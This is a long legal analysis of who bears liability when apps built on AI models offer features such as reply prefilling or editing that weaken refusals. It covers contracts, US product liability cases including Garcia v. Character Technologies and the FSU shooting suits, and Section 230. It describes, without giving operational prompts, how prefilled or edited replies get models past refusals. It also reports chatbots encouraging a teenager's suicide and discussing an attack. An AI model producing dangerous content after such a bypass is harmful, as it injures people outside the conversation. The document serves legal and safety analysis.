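Anthropic applies its Usage Policy to people who use Claude through cloud providers and authorized resellers, so a deployer that moves to Amazon Bedrock still may not bypass safeguards. But a cloud customer's financial obligations, including any indemnity, depend on which company it has contracted with and on what terms.

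A customer that buys through a reseller may still have a contract with the provider. US government agencies that buy Claude from Carahsoft, a technology reseller, still accept terms with Anthropic. Anthropic forbids customers to resell its services without express approval. xAI's agreement allows a longer chain of companies, because an order form may let a customer's own end users build the service into their products. With more companies between the provider and the person using a feature, more separate contractual promises must cover a loss before it can be passed to the company that offered the feature.

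People who use open-weight models may have made no promises of this kind to the model provider. OpenAI released its gpt-oss models under the Apache 2.0 licence, a standard open-source licence that disclaims the developer's liability and contains no ban on bypassing safeguards. A company that hosts the model can impose such a ban on its own customers, but the ban doesn't cover someone who downloads the model and runs it privately.

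### Protection that depends on keeping safeguards on

OpenAI's protection against copyright claims gives customers a financial reason to use its safety tools. Under the Service terms, a customer loses this protection for the model's outputs if the customer or its users "disabled, ignored, or did not use" relevant citation, filtering or safety features. A customer could therefore lose this protection because of one end user's choice.

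Anthropic gets a similar result by excluding claims to the extent that they arise from inputs. Suppose a user of the writing app pastes the first page of a recent novel as the start of Claude's answer, and Claude continues with the second page almost word for word. If the publisher sues the app company, its claim arises at least partly from the user's prefill, so Anthropic could refuse to cover some or all of it and leave the app company to bear that cost.

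Microsoft adopted this kind of condition early. In November 2023, it extended its copyright protection to customers using OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, provided they followed documented steps to reduce the risk of infringement. Microsoft also ran content filters by default and made customers apply for approval before switching them off.

Customers needed Microsoft's approval to run without filters, a much clearer rule than a general ban on bypassing safeguards. Applying for approval also left a record of who had asked. The copyright condition worked differently, since a customer could ignore the required steps and keep using the model, but then bore the copyright risk itself.

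Anthropic and OpenAI now require approval for some specialist work. Anthropic's cybersecurity and life sciences programs can give approved customers access with adjusted safeguards. In August, OpenAI introduced Daybreak Red, which requires separate approval, for security professionals who need models trained for tasks such as penetration testing (attacking a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses). A developer needs no comparable approval to use prefill on Claude Haiku 4.5 or logprobs on a GPT-6 model that returns them.

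### What OpenAI recommends but doesn't require

OpenAI's *Safety best practices* covers most of what a careful deployer would do. It suggests that developers require users to register, test the product against people trying to break it, give users a way to report problems and have a human monitor the reports. OpenAI also offers a free moderation tool. The guide recommends limiting how much text users can enter and, where possible, having them choose from fixed options. A button that lets users rewrite the model's answer does the opposite by letting them enter more text of their own.

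OpenAI also recommends labelling each end user's requests with a safety identifier, such as a scrambled version of an email address, so that it can link a user's suspicious requests without learning who the user is. If people can try the product without logging in, the deployer can send a session identifier instead. OpenAI says safety identifiers are "not required".

A deployer that leaves out these identifiers hasn't broken its contractual promise to follow the documentation, because the documentation makes them optional. Leaving them out probably doesn't affect copyright protection either. OpenAI withdraws that protection over unused safety features only if those features are *relevant*, and an identifier that helps trace abuse has little to do with whether an answer infringes someone's copyright.

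A negligence claim doesn't depend on what the contract requires. An injured stranger could use OpenAI's guidance as evidence that the risk was well known and that an easy precaution was available. The deployer could respond that OpenAI itself considered the precaution optional. I expect the stranger's argument to be stronger against an app that lets anonymous users rewrite answers than against one that sorts a shop's emails, because the first app's deployer has far more reason to worry about misuse.

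The stranger would still have to show that an identifier would have made a difference. If the dangerous answer came from the user's first request, OpenAI had no earlier pattern to notice. But if the same user had made forty similar attempts over a month, an identifier might have led OpenAI to warn the deployer before anyone got hurt.

Deployers also benefit from using identifiers. Under the Services Agreement, OpenAI may ask a customer to suspend an offending user's account, and can step in if the customer doesn't act promptly (8.1, Of End User Accounts). Identifiers make it easier to find that user without affecting others. OpenAI can also suspend a customer that breaks the rules itself. Anthropic's terms make the risk to deployers more obvious, because Anthropic may suspend a customer's whole service over one user's suspected violation and accepts no liability for the resulting losses.

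### What a contract can't settle

Like the indemnity, the liability cap doesn't bind an injured stranger, so it can't reduce what a court awards. The stranger also can't enforce a customer's promise to pay, because OpenAI's contract rules out rights for third parties (16.10, No Third-Party Beneficiaries). In Europe, product liability law also prevents companies from excluding their liability to an injured person by contract.

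These contracts can move the loss between the companies afterwards, but only if the company that owes the money has it. An app company with $50,000 in the bank can't pay a $2 million indemnity, and may become insolvent trying. Neither Anthropic's commercial terms nor OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to carry insurance against such a claim. The indemnity therefore protects the provider least when the customer is small, and small customers may also be the least able to pay for monitoring.

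Large buyers can get different terms. In its terms for US government buyers, OpenAI removed the customer's duty to indemnify it and lifted the liability cap for injury or death caused by OpenAI's own negligence. It also dropped its right to suspend the service merely because the customer had broken the agreement. Federal agencies generally can't promise open-ended indemnities, so the first change probably reflects public spending law more than OpenAI's view of who should pay. The agencies are still responsible for all activity under their accounts, including by end users.

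## When does American product liability law reach a feature that weakens a safeguard?

Product liability is attractive for the injured stranger in the writing-app example because, in principle, it doesn't require proof that anyone was careless. A court would probably let such a claim go ahead against an app company that gave the public a way around refusals and didn't check the output. The claim against the model provider is much harder, partly because selling access to a model through an API may not count as selling a product. Courts have resolved little of this. The fullest American ruling on a chatbot's design seems to be *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, from May 2025, which decided only that most of the lawsuit could continue. Character.AI later settled.

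### Design, warnings and components

Product liability is mostly state law. Many courts start from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability* (1998), which sets out the rules as understood by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and lawyers. Each state's courts decide whether to adopt it.

Under section 2(b), a product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced its foreseeable risks and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The stranger would therefore have to name a better design. "A safer app" is too vague, but "the same app with a classifier on its output" might be specific enough. The jury then weighs the harm the alternative would have prevented against its added cost and any loss of usefulness.

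Suppose the writing app continues 10 million replies a year, and checking them with a classifier costs a tenth of a cent each, or $10,000 a year. If the unchecked button leads to one $2 million injury every fifty years on average, the expected loss is $40,000 a year. A classifier that prevented half of those injuries would save $20,000 a year, twice its cost, so leaving it out looks unreasonable unless it also blocked a lot of harmless fiction. These figures are invented, and no real plaintiff could produce such precise ones. Although liability for defective designs is called strict, this comparison is close to asking whether the company was careless.

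Some states use other tests. In *Aubin v. Union Carbide* (2015), Florida's Supreme Court refused to make plaintiffs prove an alternative design and asked whether the product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. In California, under *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), plaintiffs can either rely on consumers' expectations or show that the design caused the injury, in which case the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. Many of the chatbot cases are in these two states. It is hard to say what an ordinary consumer expects from a chatbot after rewriting its reply, though a novelist probably expects it to continue from the rewritten text.

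A product can also be defective because its seller left out a reasonable warning (section 2(c)). The plaintiff has to show that the warning would have made a difference. In Florida, a plaintiff who never read the label or already knew the risk loses on this point. A warning doesn't excuse a dangerous design if the company could reasonably have made the product safer.

Section 5 sets the rule for components. A company that makes a defective brake is liable for a crash caused by the defect. If the brake is sound but a truck maker puts it on a truck too heavy for it, the brake maker is normally not liable. The brake maker is liable, however, if it took a substantial part in integrating the brake into the truck's design, the integration made the truck defective, and that defect caused the crash. Giving the buyer technical advice doesn't by itself count as taking a substantial part. The rule exists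 because a supplier can sell the same part to thousands of manufacturers and can't be expected to be an expert in all their products.

### Is a chatbot a product?

The Restatement defines a product as tangible personal property that a company distributes commercially for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, count as products if people distribute and use them in a similar enough way to tangible property, but services don't.

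Chatbots fit this definition badly. They are intangible, and they do harm mostly through words, which courts have usually kept out of product liability. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who used an encyclopedia to pick wild mushrooms became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. Other courts have ruled the same way on video games and films that allegedly inspired killings.

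In her *Order* (2025) in *Garcia*, Judge Anne Conway of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida reviewed many of these cases, along with others that went the other way. In 2022, a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The alleged fault was in the app itself, not in any idea it conveyed. Courts have split over social media. One California judge thought Facebook was more like a service, while another let claims proceed over particular functions of several platforms.

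It is useful to distinguish what software does from what it communicates, and prefill involves both. The "edit the reply and continue" button is a function that works the same way whatever the user types. But the stranger was hurt because somebody read instructions and followed them, which sounds a lot like the mushroom book. A plaintiff would therefore stress the button's function, while a defendant would stress the instructions.

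API access looks even more like a service, because the customer downloads nothing, pays by the token and relies on the provider's servers for every request. But the provider sells the same standard thing to everyone, as a manufacturer does, and it can spread the cost of injuries through its prices, which is a traditional argument for strict liability. Charging by use doesn't rule out a product either, since electricity is sold by the meter and can count as one. If a court decides that the API is not a product, an injured stranger can still sue the provider for negligence.

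### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI is an app for talking to AI characters. Its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, had worked at Google on a conversational model called LaMDA. They wanted to release LaMDA in 2021, but Google refused, citing its safety and fairness policies, and they left to start their own company.

According to Megan Garcia's complaint, her son Sewell Setzer III started using the app in April 2023, when he was 14, and became addicted to it within a couple of months. He mostly talked to characters based on *Game of Thrones*, and some of the conversations were sexual. His parents took away his phone in February 2024. He found it five days later and told one of the characters that he could "come home", and the character encouraged him. He died by suicide moments afterwards. Garcia sued the company, its founders and Google that October.

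The defendants asked Judge Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge must assume the plaintiff's allegations are true, so she made no findings about what had happened. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

The defendants argued that Character.AI was a service. Judge Conway held that it was a product so far as Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app rather than from "ideas or expressions" within it. Garcia had complained about sexual messages and remarks about suicide, which are content. She had also complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and gave its characters human mannerisms. The judge reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects.

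That reasoning favors plaintiffs, because almost any complaint about a chatbot's words can be reframed as a complaint about the design that allowed them. A feature like prefill fits the reasoning more easily than most of Garcia's examples, since a company adds it deliberately and can remove it without restricting any particular idea.

The defendants also claimed that the First Amendment protected the app's output as speech. The judge said she was "not prepared" to hold that it was speech at that stage, which leaves the argument available to other defendants. She found that Character.AI had no special duty to prevent Sewell's suicide because it did not have custody of him. But by releasing the app, the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control, and that was enough for negligence. On warnings, Garcia said she would have kept her son off the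 app if she had known the dangers, and the judge did not require her to show that she usually read warnings.

### Google as a component supplier

Google did not make the Character.AI app. Garcia argued that Google had supplied a component, and Google replied that none of its proprietary parts were in the app.

Judge Conway rejected Garcia's broadest argument, reasoning that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. But Garcia also alleged that the underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google", that Google contributed intellectual property, and that the app couldn't have existed without Google's chips and cloud services. The judge found that this "considerable level of involvement" supported the claim that Google took a substantial part in integrating its models into the app. She contrasted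 it with an earlier case in which a company had designed car seats with the carmaker Saturn. That collaboration did not count as substantial participation, because most components have to work inside a finished product.

Google strongly disagreed with the ruling and said it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called the ruling historic because it reached the company behind the digital infrastructure. The ruling also mattered because Google can pay a far larger judgment than Character.AI could.

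The ruling is a limited guide for other model providers. Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* describes a "complex history" in which the technology started at Google, left and then partly came back. In 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to Character.AI's model, and rehired both founders. An ordinary API customer has no such relationship with OpenAI or Anthropic. The judge also gave little attention to the difference between supplying computing power and helping to design a product. If supplying essential computing power were enough, every cloud company would be a substantial participant in its customers' software.

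Tech Justice Law Project, part of Garcia's legal team, still listed the case as active in February 2026. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reported that Character.AI had settled by June. No jury therefore decided whether the app was defective.

### Who wrote the character's replies?

Character.AI reportedly said that Sewell had rewritten some of the character's replies himself. No court examined this claim. Judge Conway had to accept Garcia's version, and she described the conversations without mentioning any edits. Even so, this is the closest thing so far to a legal dispute about conversation editing.

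The app did let users rewrite a character's reply, and the character took the new wording into account when it next answered. *Character.AI has retrained its chatbots to stop chatting up teens* describes editing as a way to add content that the company might otherwise have blocked. Michigan Public (2024), covering a later lawsuit by two Texas families, reported that the app labels such replies "edited".

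If Sewell typed an explicit line in the character's name, Character.AI has a good answer to any complaint about that line, because its model didn't write it. That answer is much weaker for the rest of the conversation. Suppose a user rewrites a character's fourth reply to make it sexual, and the model writes the fifth, sixth and seventh in the same tone. Only the fourth would be labeled, even though the model wrote the later replies to follow words it might never have produced.

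The company's defence also draws attention to how it designed its product. The company had apparently tried to stop its model from writing certain things, but it let a 14-year-old write them in the model's voice and continue from there. A plaintiff could argue that this was the defect, which under Judge Conway's reasoning would be a claim about a design choice rather than about anything a character said.

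A user's edits should matter less when the injured person is a stranger. In many states, a court reduces the damages if the injured person was partly at fault, so Character.AI could have argued that Sewell's edits should reduce his family's award, though a jury might be reluctant to blame a child. In the writing-app case, the stranger had no part in the edits, so the app company's better argument is that the user's wrongdoing broke the causal link between the app and the injury.

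To decide a dispute like this, a court would need the original reply, the edited version and the order of events, not just a label. A deployer that keeps only the edited text may be unable to prove its best defence.

### Foreseeable crimes and the Florida State shooting

American manufacturers have to allow for misuse they can reasonably foresee. A defendant can still escape liability if a "superseding cause" came between its product and the injury, and a deliberate crime often counts as one. The usual exception is when the risk of that crime was part of what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves the lock on a building's front door broken can't avoid responsibility for a burglary just because the burglar acted deliberately.

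A lawsuit against OpenAI is now testing these rules in a Florida federal court. In May 2026, the family of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued the company for designing a defective product and failing to warn the public. According to Claims Journal's *Family of Florida Mass Shooting Victim Suing OpenAI* (2026), the family alleges that the gunman talked to ChatGPT about mass shootings, the lethality of his weapons and the busiest times at the student union, and that ChatGPT never flagged these conversations.

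In a September motion, OpenAI argued that it couldn't have known about the gunman's plans and wasn't legally required to give a warning that might have stopped him (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). By October it was seeking dismissal of three suits over the shooting, arguing that it isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). The widow who brought the first suit has also had to answer a free speech defence, the question that Judge Conway left open.

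These plaintiffs are in a similar position to the stranger in the writing-app example. Madison Askins, who filed her own *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* in July, was a bystander. Since 1976, Florida has allowed foreseeable bystanders to bring strict liability claims even if they didn't use the product.

OpenAI's argument about foreseeability would be less convincing in a case about prefill. An AI company that trains a model to refuse a request has already foreseen that people will make it. If an app then offers a button that gets past the refusal, the app company can't easily say the request was a surprise. A design claim depends on the kinds of people likely to use the button, so it doesn't matter that the company may well have had no idea what this particular user was planning.

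OpenAI also disputes causation. A spokesperson said that ChatGPT's answers were factual and that the information was widely available on the internet, according to Observer Local News' *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT assisted in FSU shooting*. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that California courts ask whether the defendant's conduct was a "substantial factor" in the harm. If the user could have quickly found the same instructions with a search engine, a jury may doubt that the app contributed much.

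With prefill, the parties could test part of this by running the same request many times on the same model, with and without the user's edit. If the model refused 95 times out of 100 without the edit and 10 times out of 100 with it, the button very probably produced the answer. If it refused about as often either way, the button made little difference. The test would not cover the search engine, and the provider would have to keep the old model available.

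News outlets had reported no ruling on OpenAI's motion by early December 2026, and the other chatbot cases haven't settled the question yet either. In April, a California federal judge let the estate of a man who killed his mother and himself continue its suit against OpenAI, but the decision was about whether a parallel state case would resolve the same claims, according to Law360's *Emily Lyons v. OpenAi Foundation et al*. Many private suits against OpenAI are now part of one coordinated proceeding in California, and eight state attorneys general filed their own suits in October. Some of the October complaints allege that guardrails are easy to circumvent, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. That allegation is the most important one to follow because a court that ruled on it would have to say how hard a safeguard should be to get around.

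### The claim against the writing app

The app company would be easier to hold liable, because its product resembles the apps in *Garcia* and the Lyft case, and the stranger's complaint would be about a button the company chose to build. Section 230, the federal law that protects online platforms from some claims over other people's content, might still give it a defence.

The stranger has several alternative designs to propose:

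| Alternative design | What the novelist loses | What someone seeking dangerous instructions loses |
|---|---|---|
| Check the continued reply with a classifier | Nothing, unless it blocks dark fiction by mistake | Many of the harmful answers |
| Send the edit as an instruction and have the model write a new reply | Some control over exact wording | The ability to stop the model from opening with a refusal |
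| Limit the button to registered users and monitor repeated attempts | Anonymity | The chance to keep trying unnoticed |
| Remove the button | The feature | This way around refusals, though not others |

The classifier is the best choice for the stranger because the novelist could keep using the feature almost as before. Removing the button is the worst, since the company could fairly say that this would take the feature away from thousands of harmless users. The company could also argue that a classifier would have missed this answer, as classifiers sometimes do, so the stranger would need an expert to run the answer through one that was available at the time.

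A failure-to-warn claim is weak here. The user wanted dangerous instructions, so a notice that the button can weaken refusals would more likely have encouraged its use than deterred it. The stranger never saw the app and could not have acted on a warning.

### The claim against the model provider

If the API counts as a product, the stranger could argue that a model that accepts prefills from anyone is a defective component. The alternative design would be an API that rejects prefills and offers structured outputs, as Anthropic's now does for its newest models. The provider would answer that prefill is a general-purpose feature, that most callers use it for things like clean JSON, and that the app company decided to give the public access to it. I expect the provider would win if it ran a reasonable classifier on the output, and would have a much harder time if it relied on refusals alone.

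The claim of substantial participation will usually fail. A company that signs up online and follows the documentation has had less help from its supplier than Saturn had with its seats. Running a component isn't the same as helping to decide how a product uses it, though the stranger could argue that the provider takes part in every request because its servers generate each continuation. The claim would be realistic if the provider's engineers had helped design the button or adjusted the model to continue users' edits more readily.

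The stranger's best product claim against the provider may be failure to warn, because this time the app company could have acted on a warning. If the documentation recommended prefill for formatting and never mentioned that it can weaken refusals, the company could testify that it would have added a classifier had it known. Adding a warning to the documentation would have taken the provider almost no effort. The provider could say that published research had made the risk well known, a defense that is stronger against a large software company than against three people building a writing app. A better warning would also have made no difference to a developer who turned on prefill through LiteLLM and never opened the provider's documentation.

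A cloud platform that hosted the model might also face a claim. In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court applied strict liability to Amazon over another seller's exploding laptop battery, because Amazon was a direct link in the chain of distribution. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* notes that such rulings rest on the distribution of tangible goods. A host's position would be similar to Amazon's only if a court had already accepted that the model was a product.

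If the model is open-weight, the stranger can't blame its provider for leaving prefill switched on. The stranger would have to argue that different training would have made the refusals harder to override, and would need evidence that such training existed and worked.

### Can later removal of a feature prove that it was defective?

Under Federal Rule of Evidence 407, a plaintiff generally can't use a safety measure taken after an injury to prove negligence, a design defect or the need for a warning. Without this rule, companies might delay fixing dangerous products for fear that a fix would look like an admission of fault. A judge can still admit the evidence for other purposes, most importantly here to show that a precaution was feasible, but only if the defendant disputes that.

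Character.AI stopped minors from editing characters' replies in December 2024, about ten months after Sewell's death, and announced a ban on minors in October 2025, as Fortune (2025) reported. At a trial, Garcia probably could not have used either change to prove that the earlier design was defective. If the company had told the jury that it could not turn off editing for minors alone, she could have used the first change to contradict it. Defendants usually avoid this by conceding that the precaution was feasible and arguing that it was unnecessary.

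Whether the rule applies depends on the order of events. If someone was injured in January 2026 with the help of a prefilled answer from Claude, the rule would cover Anthropic's decision to reject prefills on Claude Opus 4.6 that February. If the injury instead happened in May, through Claude Haiku 4.5, which still accepted prefills, the change to Opus would be an earlier measure, and the rule would not exclude evidence of it. A company that withdraws a feature one model at a time therefore creates evidence about the models that keep it. Anthropic could reasonably answer that Haiku was less capable and that developers needed time to adapt.

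Many courts apply the rule only to the repair itself, not to a company's later tests or analysis, so Anthropic's remarks about partial prefills in its system card might be admissible even in the January case. State courts have their own rules, and California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version doesn't apply to strict liability claims. That could matter in the many suits against OpenAI in San Francisco.

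Most federal appeals courts don't apply Rule 407 to changes made by someone other than the defendant. In a suit against DeepSeek, for example, the stranger could probably tell the jury that Anthropic had stopped accepting prefills. This would be good evidence that a company can sell a successful model without prefills. It would be weaker evidence that DeepSeek should have stopped accepting them too, because Anthropic's stated reason was that its newer models follow instructions well enough not to need them, and a competitor's models might not.

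DeepSeek could reply that Mistral and the hosts of open-weight models still offer the feature. Common practice helps a defendant but isn't a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, even though most tug owners didn't supply radios.

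## Do the legal protections for online platforms cover a service that offers these features?

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, lets online services defeat many claims over what other people post. If it covered the writing app, the injured stranger's lawsuit could end before a jury heard about the app's design. But it probably doesn't cover the app, at least for the words the model writes. Companies have better protection against claims that they helped someone else do wrong, because the Supreme Court interpreted that kind of liability narrowly in 2023 and again in March 2026. That protection depends heavily on how a company advertises the feature, however, and the stranger can still argue that the company itself was careless.

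### What Section 230 protects

Suppose a diner posts a false review saying that a restaurant poisoned its customers. The restaurant can sue the diner but not the review site, because courts cannot treat an online service as the publisher or speaker of "information provided by another information content provider". The site keeps this protection even if it ignores the restaurant's complaints.

The word "another" is the difficulty for AI companies. *Meta’s AI assistance to advertisers defeats Section 230, court says* (2026) quotes the statute's definition of an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The same words can therefore have two providers, and a company that helped create them can lose its protection even if a user helped too.

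The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and eight other western states, asks whether the company contributed materially to what made the content unlawful. In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a site for finding roommates required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and matched them by their answers. The court held the site partly responsible for those answers, but not for what users typed into a blank comments box. A chatbot's prompt box also lets users type whatever they want, but the chatbot generates content of its own in reply.

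Section 230 has little bearing on logprobs, because a model provider whose customer has copied its model is objecting to what the customer did, not to anything published.

### Text that the user starts and the model finishes

In the writing app, the user rewrites two sentences and the model adds a paragraph. If the user's two sentences defamed somebody, the app company would have an ordinary Section 230 defence for them. Character.AI would have the same defence for any line that Sewell Setzer wrote in a character's name. But dangerous instructions will usually be in the part the model wrote.

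The closest ruling is about advertising. In *Bouck v. Meta*, investors alleged that scammers had used Meta's AI tools to create Facebook ads for a stock fraud. A scammer could type in a promise of huge weekly returns, and the tool would produce ads that repeated the promise and added new text and images. In March 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg of the federal court in Northern California accepted that the tool needed the scammers' "inspiration" but said the resulting language was "still the creation of Meta". On the same day, he dismissed a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*, whose plaintiffs complained only that Meta's software had shown the scammers' ads to more people.

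By this reasoning, the model's paragraph isn't the user's work just because the user wrote the sentences before it. *Bouck* is weak authority, however. The judge was assuming that the investors' allegations were true, and in June he dismissed their case because federal securities law blocked it, as Eric Goldman's *Section 230 Doesn’t Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026) recounts. Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, reads the March ruling as covering only new material. If a user pasted in a complete set of dangerous instructions and the model merely repeated them, the company would have a much better defence.

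Companies can argue that a model's output depends on what the user asked for. The Regulatory Review's *Section 230 and AI-Driven Platforms* makes a similar argument that a chatbot can't be the sole speaker of its output. In an earlier paper that Reason quotes, Goldman suggested that the law might treat the model and the user as "some kind of co-creators". That sounds fair, but it doesn't obviously help the company, since a party responsible "in part" for content is also a content provider.

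The app company can argue that the text came from "another" provider, because the model provider's model wrote the paragraph and the app only displayed it. A cloud platform hosting the model could argue the same, but the model provider could not. Courts seem not to have ruled on this argument. Accepting it would be odd, because the company that gave the public the button would be immune while the company that trained the model would not. The stranger would answer that the app company did far more than display text, because it built the button, wrote the system prompt and sent the edited reply to the model.

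### Lemmon v. Snap and claims about a feature's design

The stranger could also avoid the question of who wrote the text by suing over the feature itself. Section 230 applies only when a claim treats the company as a publisher or speaker, and a claim about a feature may not do that.

In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that Section 230 didn't bar a claim over the design of Snapchat's speed filter, which displayed a user's speed over a photo or video. Three young men had died in Wisconsin in 2017 when their car left the road at about 113 miles an hour, shortly after one of them opened the filter. Two sets of parents sued Snap, alleging that many users believed the app would reward them for recording a speed above 100. The court reasoned that Snap had a duty to design a reasonably safe product and could have removed the filter without monitoring or changing anything its users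 posted. It didn't decide whether the filter was defective.

The writing app's button resembles the speed filter, since the company built it and could remove it. But the stranger was hurt because somebody read the text, whereas speeding is dangerous even if nobody sees the photo. Other design claims have failed because of that difference. In *Estate of Bride v. Yolo Technologies* (2024), the Ninth Circuit barred product claims against an anonymous messaging app because they were really about harassing messages that other users had sent.

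This complicates the stranger's choice of alternative design. An output classifier is the best proposal under product liability law, but it is riskier under Section 230, because a claim that the company should have screened text before showing it sounds a lot like treating the company as a publisher. Changing the button so that the model writes a fresh reply, with the user's edit as an instruction, is closer to removing the speed filter. The stranger can still propose the classifier if the court accepts that the model's paragraph wasn't third-party content, because to use the defence the company has to show both that the claim treats it as a publisher and that the content came from a third party.

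State courts have also become more receptive to design claims. On 10 April 2026, the highest court in Massachusetts allowed the state to sue Meta over Instagram features that allegedly addict children. The court rejected Meta's argument that the claim necessarily involved users' posts because the features exist to deliver them, according to Crowell & Moring's *In Massachusetts, Section 230 Does Not Immunize Meta*. The law firm Benesch reports that a California jury has also found Meta and YouTube liable for addictive features.

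### What has happened in the chatbot cases

Few chatbot cases have depended on Section 230. A commentator quoted by Fortune (2025) said Character.AI didn't raise it in *Garcia*, and took this as a sign that companies doubt the defence. *OpenAI denies liability in teen suicide lawsuit, cites ‘misuse’ of ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI did raise it against the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide after long conversations with ChatGPT. Yet according to the law firm Boies Schiller Flexner, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had appeared to distance AI companies from Section 230 at a Senate hearing in 2023.

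Courts have mostly decided these cases on ordinary legal grounds rather than under Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a Georgia court rejected a defamation claim because ChatGPT's warnings meant no reasonable person would have taken the false statements as fact, and because OpenAI had worked hard to reduce such errors. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) describes this case and *Garcia* as part of a shift towards claims that don't involve Section 230. Google, by contrast, failed in July 2026 to end a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck over false statements by its AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

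In the first half of 2026, the Daily Journal wrote that no court had explicitly extended Section 230 to text generated by AI. This is only limited evidence that the protection doesn't apply, because courts have seldom had to decide the question. In August, Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026) still called it an issue of first impression, meaning one that courts have yet to settle. The same article describes *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), in which a California federal court held that a platform doesn't lose its protection by using AI to moderate content. A company with a Section 230 defence therefore shouldn't have to fear losing it by adding a classifier.

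### When is a company responsible for helping someone else do wrong?

Section 230 doesn't apply to federal copyright claims, so in copyright cases the courts had to decide when the maker of a general-purpose tool is liable for its customers' infringement. The Supreme Court first did this under the current copyright statute in *Sony v. Universal City Studios* (1984). Film studios sued to hold Sony liable for customers who used its Betamax video recorder to copy films illegally. The Court refused because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later.

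In *MGM v. Grokster* (2005), the Court ruled against Grokster, which distributed software that people used to copy files, mostly music and films, from each other's computers. Like the Betamax, the software had lawful uses, but Grokster had taken "active steps" to encourage infringement, including marketing itself to users of Napster, a service already notorious for pirated music. The Court also treated Grokster's failure to develop filters against infringement as evidence of intent, though it said that such a failure wouldn't be enough on its own.

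In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook under a federal law against knowingly giving substantial assistance to terrorism. The family alleged that the companies knew the group used their services and did too little to remove it. The Supreme Court unanimously held that this wasn't enough, because the companies hadn't consciously taken part in the attack and their recommendation software treated the group's posts like anybody else's. The Court ruled on aiding and abetting and left the scope of Section 230 undecided.

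*Cox v. Sony* followed on 25 March 2026. Music companies had won a $1 billion verdict against Cox, an internet provider that kept serving customers after repeated notices that their accounts were being used for piracy. All nine justices voted to reverse. For the majority, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that a company is liable for contributing to its users' infringement only if it intended the infringement, and that a copyright owner can prove this in two ways:

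- The company induced the infringement, as Grokster did.
- The company provided a service tailored to infringement, meaning one without substantial lawful uses.

A company isn't liable merely because it knows that some customers will infringe, or because it keeps serving a particular customer it knows to infringe. Lower courts had often held companies liable if they knew about infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa writes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* that the majority "seemingly rejected" that standard.

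Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win because it hadn't intended to help its customers infringe. But she thought the majority limited the law unnecessarily, because *Sony* and *Grokster* left room for other theories, such as aiding and abetting. She also warned that internet providers would now have little reason to act against repeat infringers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026).

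Under the Cox ruling, if a user pastes in the first page of a novel and the model writes out the second, the publisher can no longer hold the app company responsible for the user's infringement merely because the company knew that people did this. The publisher might still argue that the company made the copy itself. It could also claim vicarious liability, which applies to defendants that profit directly from infringement they could have stopped. Cox was not liable under that rule because it charged a flat monthly fee. A model provider that charges by the token earns a little from every infringing request, although a court would probably want proof that infringement helped attract customers.

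### Does Cox protect companies when someone is hurt?

*Cox* is a copyright case, and much of its reasoning doesn't apply to injury claims. The majority was reluctant to expand liability partly because Congress usually says so in a statute when it wants to hold one party liable for another's wrong. The stranger's claims would mostly come from state tort law, which judges have developed without direction from Congress.

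The stranger can also claim negligence or a defective design, and neither claim requires proof that the company intended harm. Evidence that wouldn't help a copyright owner after *Cox* may even be the stranger's best evidence of negligence. If the app company received fifty complaints about people using its button to get dangerous instructions and did nothing, the complaints would show that the danger was foreseeable, even though they wouldn't show that the company wanted anyone hurt.

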